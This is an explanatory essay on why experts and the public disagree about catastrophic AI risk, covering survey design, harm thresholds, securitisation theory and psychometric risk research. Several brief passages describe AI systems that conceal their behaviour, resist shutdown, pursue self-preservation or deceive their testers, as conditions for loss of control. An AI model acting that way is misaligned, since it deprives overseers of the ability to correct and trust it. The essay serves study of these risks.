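# Why experts and the public judge catastrophic AI risk differently

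## What is compared when experts and the public disagree about AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large-scale harm or helps people cause it. Researchers, company staff, officials and citizens disagree about how big that chance is and how much it matters, and experts also disagree among themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

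Scholars explain such disagreements in several ways. Securitisation theory, which comes from international relations, holds that a danger becomes a threat when an audience accepts it as one. Psychologists and sociologists look at how people perceive risk and whom they trust. All of these explanations assume that the two groups really disagree, but they may only appear to because they pictured different harms or answered different questions.

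### The hazards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and software agents) into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The arguments about catastrophe mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control, and gradual social damage.

In malicious use, someone who intends harm gets some of the necessary skill from AI. Criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Biological weapons could do far more damage. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still stop people who have the instructions.

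Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system must have capabilities that could defeat human oversight, such as concealing its behaviour, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. It must tend to use them that way. And people must have deployed it where it has the access to do harm. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked these capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.

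Because all three conditions have to hold, moderate differences of opinion about each one compound. Suppose one expert gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and another gives each 20%. The first expert's overall estimate is 12.5%, and the second's is 0.8%. The estimates differ by a factor of two and a half on each condition and by a factor of more than fifteen overall.

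Gradual social damage from AI involves no attacker or moment of takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the extreme version, in which people lose influence over the economy and other social systems bit by bit until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. The paper argues that ordinary people have leverage because states and firms need their labour and consent, which they can withhold by striking, voting or shopping elsewhere, and that this leverage weakens if AI replaces their labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, contrasts this gradual loss with older scenarios in which AI systems seize control quickly.

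People who say "AI risk" may mean any of these. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one of Field's respondents named the belief that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slowly accumulating harms. The categories also overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 kinds of risk. They acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

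### Catastrophic and existential risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a catastrophe "existential" only if humanity could not recover from it. This includes extinction, but also a permanent dystopia, even if most people survive. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They compare this with a forecasting tournament that set its threshold at 800 million deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 that included a question about an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people, a toll on the scale of a major accident or attack. The largest of these death tolls is 16 million times the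 smallest, so a probability is almost meaningless without its threshold.

Even a stated threshold can cover very different events. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Saeri study, published a severity scale online whose top level for physical harm runs from one million deaths to an existential threat to humanity. An expert who imagined a $100 billion financial loss and an expert who imagined human extinction would both have assigned their probabilities to the top level. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some AI-related risks already cause more than that in damage each year.

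### Who counts as an expert

Nobody licenses AI experts, so each research team sets its own definition. Field required graduate-level coursework in machine learning or a year of professional experience in it, and found most of the candidates among authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Saeri and colleagues wanted people who knew about the harms of AI, so they required two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Field's definition includes a machine-learning engineer who has never thought about catastrophe, while the other may include a think-tank lawyer who has never trained a model.

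The groups classed as experts know different things. Academic AI researchers understand how the systems learn, but many have not read the arguments about catastrophe. Among Field's respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Safety researchers know that literature well but were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. Laboratory staff may see systems before release, and policy analysts know more about what a regulator could enforce.

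Experts also have different interests. Safety researchers usually chose the field because the danger seemed serious, while laboratory employees' income depends on AI development continuing. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy stake. The "expert view" therefore depends on the mix of people surveyed, though having an interest doesn't make someone's answer wrong. In Field's survey, safety researchers rejected the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards it.

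Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, and they need not know much about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report of a monthly survey known as LEAP, separates them from experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists) and from the general public. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists for their own study because distinguishing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accept poorer calibration as a result. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Superforecasters have shown good calibration on questions that resolved within months or a few years, but no one has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

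### Five things a survey can measure

Surveys about AI risk contain at least five kinds of question, and headlines tend to report all of them as "concern".

| What the survey measures | A question of that kind |
|---|---|
| Worry | How concerned are you that AI will cause a catastrophe? |
| Estimated probability | What is the chance that AI causes more than one million deaths by 2035? |
| Priority | Should governments put this problem ahead of pandemics or climate change? |
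| Tolerable risk | What is the highest chance of such an event that you would accept? |
| Policy support | Should a developer need a licence to train the most powerful systems? |

Even experts do not always worry most about the risks they judge most severe. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to spread 100 points across five levels of harm for each risk, and separately to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns and twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may come from who answered each question, since experts judged severity only within their own specialities but chose their top concerns from the full list.

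Answers about worry also depend on how the question is worded. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two answers are consistent because respondents judge whether a risk is "overstated" against the claims they have heard. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% can think that Yampolskiy's 99% is too high and still want colleagues to take the risk seriously.

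Probabilities depend on the conditions they assume, even though they look more exact. Saeri and colleagues asked for one set on the assumption that governments and companies add no new AI-specific safeguards, and another on the assumption that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Respondents who aren't told which future to assume will choose one without saying so. Readers also can't add up the chances of separate risks, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If each of those 18 had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event.

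Priority depends on more than probability. A person may rank a likely disaster low because nothing can be done about it, or an unlikely one high because prevention is cheap. In a 2023 public statement, many prominent AI scientists called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both sign it.

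Tolerable risk is the measure that readers most easily confuse with probability. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the Saeri study, told MIT Sloan that people in nuclear power or aviation would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. The comparison is reasonable, but the study's expert panel did not make it. The panel supplied the probabilities, and Thompson and his colleagues took the standard of tolerability from other industries. A member of the public might set the limit even lower, since the panel judged that AI users and the public are the most vulnerable to the harms and have little responsibility for preventing them.

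### A worked example

Suppose that two neighbours, Amira and Tom, both think there is a 1% chance that AI will kill a million people in the next ten years. A pollster who asked only for probabilities would record them as agreeing.

Amira judges AI as she would judge a dam above a town. She will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster over the decade, however much electricity the dam produces. A 1% chance is a hundred times her limit, so she calls the risk alarming.

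Tom has no fixed limit on the risk he will accept. He multiplies a 1% chance by a million deaths, gets 10,000 expected deaths, and compares them with the 50,000 lives he expects AI to save over the same ten years by speeding up medical research. He concludes that AI is well worth having and tells the pollster that people overstate the danger.

Now suppose Tom learns that the research will probably save only 5,000 lives. He reverses his verdict, although he still puts the chance at 1%. The same news doesn't change Amira's verdict, because her limit doesn't depend on benefits. To change her mind, somebody would have to persuade her that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 or that her limit is too strict. Better forecasts could help with estimating the chance, but how strict the limit should be is a question of values that forecasts can't settle.

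Tom and Amira could still both vote for a law that requires safety tests and halves the risk but delays medical progress, which would lead to 2,000 deaths. On his original figures, Tom supports it because he expects it to prevent 5,000 deaths and cause 2,000. Amira supports it too, though the remaining 0.5% risk is still fifty times what she would accept.

### Three senses of convergence

When researchers report that expert and public views are converging, they may mean any of three things. Convergence in probability means the two groups' estimates for the same event by the same date move closer together. Convergence in ranking means they come to rank the dangers in the same order. Convergence in policy means they come to favour the same measures.

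People can disagree in one of these ways without disagreeing in the others. If experts give cyberattack, loss of control and mass unemployment chances of 20%, 10% and 5%, and the public gives them 4%, 2% and 1%, both groups rank the risks in the same order, but the experts' probabilities are five times higher. Amira and Tom agree on the probability and on the testing law, but disagree about whether to be alarmed.

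Disagreements about AI risk also differ in what could resolve them. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. This procedure can remove disagreement caused by a misread definition, but the experts still differed sharply on the probability of the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disputes over who is exposed to a risk, which evidence could in principle resolve, from disputes over who ought to be responsible for it, which are mostly about values.

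### What a sample can show

A median is the middle answer, and extreme answers barely affect it. If nine experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 40 and 90%, their median is 3%, but their mean, the sum divided by nine, is about 17%. Comparing one group's mean with another's median may therefore show a gap created by the different statistics. Saeri and colleagues report mean probabilities, so two or three very worried experts in a small group can raise a figure.

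A representative sample resembles a population, such as the adults of one country, because the pollster either chose people at random or weighted their answers to match the population in traits such as age, sex and education. For a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error from chance alone is roughly three percentage points either way. A representative sample supports claims about how the population would answer a question, but it cannot show that respondents had thought about the question before the poll.

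Most expert surveys rely on volunteers. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 respondents. At most about ten were safety researchers, too few for a reliable average, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations through two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 people took part; another channel was a form experts could use to nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Field raises the same problem and reports answers by career, which helps with an uneven mix of careers. Within each career, though, the people who replied may still differ from those who didn't.

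## How securitisation theory explains a shared sense of threat

Amira and Tom each judged their 1% risk alone. Securitisation theory is about how a group comes to treat a danger as a threat, and what the group then lets its leaders do.

The theory dates from the late 1980s, when most security scholars studied military force and assumed that some things were inherently threatening. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, asked how an issue comes to count as a threat. They set out their answer in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

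### From a warning to an accepted threat

Suppose a health minister tells parliament that a new virus will bring down the country within weeks, and asks for the power to close the borders and rule by decree. The minister is the "securitising actor". The virus is the existential threat, and the country is the referent object, the thing whose survival is at stake. Rule by decree is the exceptional measure, which ordinary politics would not permit. Parliament is the audience. The minister has made only a securitising move until parliament agrees, and the move fails if parliament refuses, however dangerous the virus is.

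If the same minister asks for 2,000 more hospital beds in next year's budget, that is ordinary politics. Members can weigh the beds against schools or tax cuts and settle on 1,200.

Acceptance doesn't require the government to use its new powers. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes the 1998 book as requiring only that the claim gain "enough resonance" for a government to be able to justify emergency measures. If parliament accepted that a virus was a threat, the virus would have become a security issue even if it died out before the minister signed any decrees.

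The book also lists conditions that make success more likely. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) divides these into internal and external conditions. Internally, the speaker has to follow the form of a security claim, which presents a threat to survival and a way to block it. Externally, the speaker needs a position from which people will take the claim seriously, and it helps if the audience already associates the object with danger. For example, most people need less explanation to see tanks on a border as a threat than to see a software flaw as one.

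### What "intersubjective" means

Scholars call a threat in this sense intersubjective, meaning it exists through shared acceptance. Money works similarly. A banknote buys bread because each shopkeeper expects other people to take it. The paper's physical properties or one shopper's opinion would not be enough.

Shared acceptance of a threat is different from most people privately believing in it. Suppose 70 of a parliament's 100 members privately think that AI could wipe out humanity, but each expects colleagues to laugh at the idea. Nobody proposes emergency powers, because nobody expects support. An anonymous poll would find that a large majority believes in the threat, yet the parliament has not accepted it. If a respected member then gives a speech and the 70 learn that they agree, AI can become a shared threat within an afternoon, although no one's estimate of the danger has changed.

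Securitisation theory separates a hazard's power to do harm from its political status, so explaining how people came to see a threat does not imply that the danger is imaginary. A virus infects even people who deny that it exists. The public can accept a threat that does not exist, and governments can be slow to act on a real one. Balzacq and his co-authors recall that George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but inspectors found no such stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Specialists had known since the first computers that computers were vulnerable, but according to a study by Johan Eriksson that Balzacq and colleagues describe, governments began to treat this as a security matter only in the late 1990s.

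Balzacq and colleagues make both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. They write at one point that whether something counts as a security issue does not depend on its objective features, which, taken literally, would make evidence irrelevant. Elsewhere they write that security issues do not *necessarily* reflect material circumstances. The weaker version is easier to defend, since a parliament that can see hospital wards filling up will probably find the minister more convincing.

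Either version of the theory could help explain why one audience believes Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and another believes LeCun's estimate of zero, but neither version provides probabilities or shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Audiences, context and the speaker's standing

In the 1998 book, securitisation depends on the audience's agreement, but the book contains little about who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it has agreed. Wæver has acknowledged that the term "audience" needs a better definition, and much of the later research is an attempt to supply one.

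Mark Salter, whose work Balzacq and colleagues discuss, distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, in which audiences expect different things of a speaker. A vivid story about an AI system escaping its creators might hold a television audience but fail at a machine-learning conference, where listeners expect an experiment. A careful paper about a model that deceived its testers might succeed at the conference but fail on television. Some of the disagreement between experts and the public could therefore arise because the same warning meets one audience's expectations but not the other's.

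Audiences also differ in the kind of support they can give. Paul Roe distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win the public's moral support but secured Parliament's agreement, and British troops went to war. Balzacq and colleagues use the term "enabling audience" for the body whose consent empowers someone to act. For AI policy, that would usually be a legislature, a cabinet or a regulator. A poll of citizens measures the opinion of an audience that may not be able to block a policy by refusing its support.

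Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the original theory paid too much attention to the speaker. He treats securitisation as a strategic practice whose result depends on the context, the audience's psychology and culture, and the power of both speaker and listener. The context includes the immediate occasion, such as a summit or an interview, and the wider society with its institutions, classes and memories.

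Research on avian flu shows how much the wider society can affect a government's attempt to present something as a threat. Melissa Curley and Jonathan Herington compared Vietnam and Indonesia, whose governments both tried to present the disease this way. Vietnam's centralised state carried the authorities' message to the public with little resistance. Indonesia's local administrations had more autonomy and repeatedly frustrated the leaders in Jakarta. Vietnam's government also appealed to the economy, while Indonesia's appealed to the injustice of poor countries' limited access to vaccines.

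A speaker's standing depends on who is listening. Georgios Karyotis and Stratos Patrikios studied attitudes to immigration in Greece, where politicians had softened their language about immigrants. The change had little effect on religious Greeks who were more exposed to the Orthodox Church's anti-immigrant sentiments. If AI warnings work the same way, a company executive who stops talking about catastrophe may not reassure people who first heard about it from a scientist they trust.

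### The act of warning and its effects

The Copenhagen School's writings are in tension over whether securitisation requires an audience's acceptance. Wæver wrote that something is by definition a security problem when elites declare it to be one, but in the 1998 book he co-wrote, securitisation depends on the audience accepting the claim.

The tension goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose work on "speech acts" inspired the theory. Austin distinguished what people do *in* saying something, such as promising or ordering (the illocutionary act), from what they bring about *by* saying it, such as frightening or persuading someone (the perlocutionary act). A captain's order to abandon ship gives the passengers a duty to leave, whether or not they feel afraid. A passenger who shouts the same words may cause more panic but hasn't given an order.

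Vuori wants researchers to separate the act of securitisation from its effect on the audience. On his reading, a speaker who presents something as a security matter tries to change rights and duties, for example by claiming permission to break a rule. A researcher can identify that act from the words and the conventions around them, but needs separate evidence to show whether anyone felt fear or changed their mind. Vuori also worries that if the context produced securitisation by itself, no speaker would be responsible for it.

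Balzacq's approach is better suited to explaining why two audiences react differently to the same words, because it examines how the audiences differ. Vuori's distinction guards against the easy mistake of assuming that an alarming speech alarmed the public.

### Threat framing and risk framing

Climate change fits the original theory badly. Governments have described it as a danger for decades, but have mostly responded with targets, treaties and insurance schemes that look little like emergency rule. Olaf Corry concluded that speakers can either say that something will directly destroy what the audience values unless someone stops it (threat framing), or that certain conditions make harm possible and should be managed in advance (risk framing).

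*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues that compares the two framings with ordinary politics, and finds both in American government texts on AI. The table below summarises the scheme, with invented examples about AI and biological weapons.

| | Threat framing | Risk framing | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
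| The problem | A direct danger to survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | One issue among many that policy can adjust |
| The response | Defend against the danger | Improve governance and resilience | Trade the issue off against other goods |
| What the framing justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromise |
| Example | "Terrorists are about to use these models. The state must seize them." | "These models make an attack easier to plan. Developers must test and restrict them." | "Restrictions would slow medical research. Parliament should weigh the costs." |

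Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann combine the threat and risk framings with three levels of referent object (the territory, the individual and the planet), which gives six ways to talk about climate security. The same six categories work for AI. A warning that a rival state's AI will disable the power grid frames AI as a threat to the territory. A warning that dependence on chatbots could gradually weaken people's judgement frames AI as a risk to the individual.

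People who reject one framing may accept another. An engineer may call the claim "AI will kill us all unless governments take over the laboratories" overstated and still support mandatory testing. Framing may help explain why Field's respondents could call the risks overstated and still want researchers to be concerned.

### Threats to all of humanity

Buzan and Wæver's 2009 concept of macrosecuritisation extends the theory to referent objects larger than a state, where a referent object is the thing said to be under threat. Many smaller security issues are then organised around one global danger. If governments came to accept AI as a threat to humanity, they might treat chip exports, laboratory security and military software as parts of a single problem.

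The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why this so rarely happens. In his dissertation abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that no world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the great powers decide together. Their leaders may see the danger as a threat to humanity that states must cooperate against, or as the prospect of a rival state gaining an advantage. Which view prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how strongly domestic groups push their own version, and what leaders themselves believe. Macrosecuritisation fails when leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

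One of Sears's cases is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises recent research building on Sears's work, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government. The American government's Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed cooperative controls that, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, depended on Soviet participation. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) quotes his opening: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

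Baruch's speech was a nearly complete securitising move. He had official standing, he described a danger to everyone alive, and he asked states to give up control of their most powerful weapon. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. The same summary describes President Truman as only half persuaded that the bomb required such measures, and suggests that Stalin never considered the idea. Sears's first condition was unfavourable because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so a Soviet leader could reasonably fear that a ban would make that inequality permanent.

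Stalin could have believed that atomic weapons endangered humanity and still refused a plan that he feared would benefit his rival. We therefore can't tell from his refusal whether he believed in the danger.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the article behind the summary, adds a problem of timing. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. By the time they broadly agreed that it did, states had built their defences around it, and getting rid of it had become difficult and expensive. If AI follows the same pattern, agreement about the danger could come after economies and armies depend on the technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the same period, draws the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

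Sears's classification of successes and failures is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, reports that Sears counted biological weapons among the dangers on which the great powers had agreed to take extraordinary action. Belfield doubts this, because the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention was much less successful if judged by whether states complied with it rather than by whether they agreed to it.

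### Who would speak for humanity?

Sears wanted to change policy as well as explain it. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a framework that would put humanity's survival at the centre of security policy, partly because he thought national security thinking could make these dangers worse.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in an article also titled *Existential security*, object that such a framework could give more power to those who already have it. They argue that the referent object, "humanity", suggests a single group with a common interest and hides that some people create extreme risks while others are more exposed to them. Powerful groups have also used the word to exclude people they considered less than fully human.

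Hobson and Corry next distinguish threats from risks. A threat is imminent, and an emergency can end once the threat passes. Risks are conditions that could someday lead to a catastrophe. These are everywhere and never run out, so emergency powers against them might never end. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

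They also doubt that security can work at the planetary level unchanged. Its practices developed around sovereign states, and a sovereign decides what the emergency is and what to do about it. In a planetary emergency, someone has to make those decisions for the planet, and they suspect it would be a "global security elite" working within existing hierarchies.

Hobson and Corry argue from history and the meaning of the concepts, but they give no example of existential-risk policy having already had this effect. Sears's findings suggest that the great powers usually fail to act for humanity at all, so a global emergency government seems unlikely. A more likely danger is that one powerful state pursues its own advantage and describes this as protecting everyone.

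Sears died in March 2023, before the article appeared, but he had seen part of the problem. Belfield quotes him asking in 2020 who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitting that his own work had obscured differences. He answered that priorities for all of humanity need a truly global discussion. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, has since connected the idea to "common security" and better relations between the great powers. That might restrain a single dominant state, but the great powers would still make decisions for everyone else, so much of the objection seems to stand.

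### The 2023 statement on extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included scientists and the heads of leading AI companies.

Most of the Copenhagen School's elements are easy to find in the statement. The signatories are the speakers, extinction is the existential threat, and humanity is the referent object, as the word "extinction" implies. The call for exceptional measures is much weaker, because a "priority" could mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban. The audience is also unclear, although "global" suggests governments everywhere.

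The statement also mixes the two framings, so it is best described as a partial securitising move. Its references to extinction and nuclear war belong to the language of existential threat, but it is about reducing a risk and contains no enemy or deadline.

In Vuori's terms, signing the statement was itself an act, distinct from its effects on readers. The signatories put their reputations behind the claim that extinction belongs on the political agenda. From then on, a minister who dismissed it as science fiction had to contradict a list of well-known scientists. We can't tell from the text whether the statement frightened or persuaded anyone.

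We can imagine how a hospital nurse and a defence ministry official might receive the statement. The nurse has never heard of most of the scientists. She knows that some signatories run AI companies, and wonders why they keep building something they consider so dangerous. She has worked through a pandemic, so that comparison means something to her, but the AI she uses at work mostly gets patients' notes wrong. She decides that the danger may be real. No one has asked her to support anything in particular, so she does nothing.

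The official or her colleagues may have met some of the signatories. Hobson and Corry note that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak met AI industry leaders in 2023 to discuss existential risks. The official's ministry already plans and budgets for nuclear war, so it can easily take on another catastrophic risk. But her job is to protect one country, so she concludes that the worst outcome would be a rival state building the most powerful AI first, and she recommends a secret programme to get ahead.

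Both women could truthfully tell a pollster that they took the statement seriously. The nurse accepts that there is a danger but has not consented to any measure against it. The official wants an exceptional measure, but to protect a different referent object, and her programme might increase the danger the signatories had in mind.

### The charge of circularity

A researcher might infer from a government's emergency rules for AI that the audience must have accepted AI as a threat. If she then uses this acceptance to explain the rules, her argument is circular, because she inferred the acceptance from the rules.

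Critics have good reason to make this charge. Balzacq and colleagues call the 1998 book's criteria for acceptance vague. They describe a study of trafficking in Central Asia that tried to improve on those criteria by treating a change in policy as the indicator of securitisation. This invites the researcher's mistake. Vuori raises a related worry that a scholar who already knows a warning succeeded can search the historical background for features that favoured it, and will almost always find some.

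Without an agreed criterion, researchers can also count the same case as either a success or a failure. Eriksson's study of computer security in Sweden treated an issue as securitised once it reached the political agenda. Myriam Dunn Cavelty called the securitisation of cyberattacks in the United States a failure because the government relied on ordinary risk management. Cyberattacks had certainly reached the agenda there, so the case was a success by Eriksson's standard. Stritzel (2007) criticised contradictory applications like these and quoted Wæver's admission that studies using the theory follow no standard format.

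Vuori avoids circular reasoning by studying the speech act and how it changes rights and duties. This approach is consistent, but it does not address why one audience agreed and another did not.

The other solution is to measure acceptance and policy separately. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq even though the public had not accepted the case for war. Policies can also change with little public argument. Tugba Basaran found that governments had used ordinary laws to create waiting zones in airports, where people have fewer rights. Because policy is a poor guide to acceptance, researchers need to ask the audience directly, preferably before the authorities act. They should also decide in advance what counts as acceptance and which features of the context matter. Their studies should include warnings that failed, since Balzacq and colleagues find that the literature has mostly studied successes.

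These precautions answer the criticism when researchers can identify and question an audience, such as voters or members of a parliament. They help much less with macrosecuritisation, whose audiences Buzan and Wæver themselves described as very difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify.

### What the theory predicts

If the speaker's standing matters, audiences should accept the same warning about AI more readily from some speakers than from others, and the most persuasive speaker should differ between audiences. Researchers can test this by randomly varying the name attached to a message. If the name never made any difference, that would be strong evidence against Balzacq's version of the theory. A difference would be weaker evidence for it, because psychologists who study trust would also expect one.

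Acceptance should also depend on how well the warning fits the audience's experience. The 1998 book uses this to explain why most attempts to securitise the environment led only to ordinary political debate, since the dangers were too distant. Ralf Bendrath, Johan Eriksson and Giampiero Giacomello found that the attacks of 11 September 2001, which involved no computer hacking, made Americans more inclined to discuss cyber threats as terrorism rather than as conflict between states. By the same logic, a serious cyberattack by an AI system should increase acceptance of warnings about cyberattacks more than of warnings about extinction. If both rose equally, general anxiety about AI would explain the change better than fit with experience.

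The choice of referent object, the thing said to be threatened, should matter even when the hazard and its probability stay the same. Translators might react more strongly to a warning that AI threatens their occupation than to one that it threatens the species, and defence officials might react most strongly to a threat to the nation. Tom, who cares only about expected deaths, would react the same way to each warning. If most people were like him, a forecast of the death toll would be enough to predict their reactions, and this part of the theory would add nothing.

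People who believe in a danger will not necessarily consent to exceptional measures. Surveys on nuclear war are consistent with this. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* reports that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt unable to do anything about it. Governments can also hold back because they object to who would be in charge, even if they accept the science. Shirley Scott argues that attempts to securitise climate change internationally have lost ground because some states do not want the UN Security Council to gain more powers. Surveys that ask about exceptional measures against AI therefore need to specify who would hold the new powers.

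These expectations could all hold for people who never discuss AI with anyone. A more distinctive test would draw on the theory's claim that acceptance is shared. A pollster could tell a random half of respondents how many of their fellow citizens regard AI as a threat to humanity. If the theory is right and the figure is higher than people had assumed, that half should become more willing to support exceptional measures, even if their own estimates of the danger stay the same. Conformity could produce the same pattern, so the pollster would also need to ask whether respondents now saw the measures as legitimate or were just going along with the majority.

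## What research on earlier hazards says about expert and lay judgement

Experts and the public disagreed about nuclear power in the 1970s, a decade before securitisation theory appeared. Psychologists and sociologists who studied that dispute, and later ones over food, waste and the climate, developed their own explanations. Some of these explanations compete with securitisation theory, and others fill gaps in it.

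### How people rate hazards

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, in *Rating the Risks* (1979), asked people to score the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Respondents gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item they judged twice as risky got a 20. Psychologists call this way of measuring perceived risk the psychometric approach. The respondents were a group of risk experts and three lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (a business and service organisation).

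The League and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30. The Active Club put it eighth and the experts put it twentieth. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but the experts ranked them seventh and the League twenty-second.

The groups seem to have meant different things by "risk". For 25 of the hazards, the researchers found technical estimates of how many people died each year. The experts' ratings followed those figures so closely that the experts appear to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. The League and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, even though they thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so mistaken guesses about death tolls don't explain their view of it.

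Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year was disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people and had a chance of about one in two million of happening in any year. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because the study's figure covers only prompt deaths, while respondents may have been counting later cancers too. In 1978 a review committee also concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty, though the committee could not say by how much.

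Respondents then rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people faced it voluntarily and whether scientists understood it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers reduced them to two factors. Later researchers usually call one of them dread, which covers how frightening, deadly and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems. The other is how unfamiliar and poorly understood the hazard is. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale.

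The experts described nuclear power much as everyone else did, as unfamiliar, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but none of these qualities was related to their risk scores. The League's and students' scores, by contrast, could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, lethality and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Tom's method of multiplying probabilities by deaths is closer to the experts' approach.

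*The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that the public still sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks, and medical X-rays and natural radon gas as much lower ones. It also reports that most radiation experts consider nuclear power less risky than the public does, and X-rays and radon more risky. Slovic attributes part of the difference to trust in the people who manage the hazard.

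On this account, an AI system that could escape human control would be likely to alarm lay people even if it had never killed anyone, because it is unfamiliar, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. A chatbot that someone chooses to use every day has almost none of these traits. A survey about "AI" that doesn't specify which kind it means may therefore record two quite different reactions as one.

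### Are experts more accurate?

The evidence that experts judge risk accurately while the public judges it emotionally is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judged risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate the effects of expertise from those of social and demographic differences.

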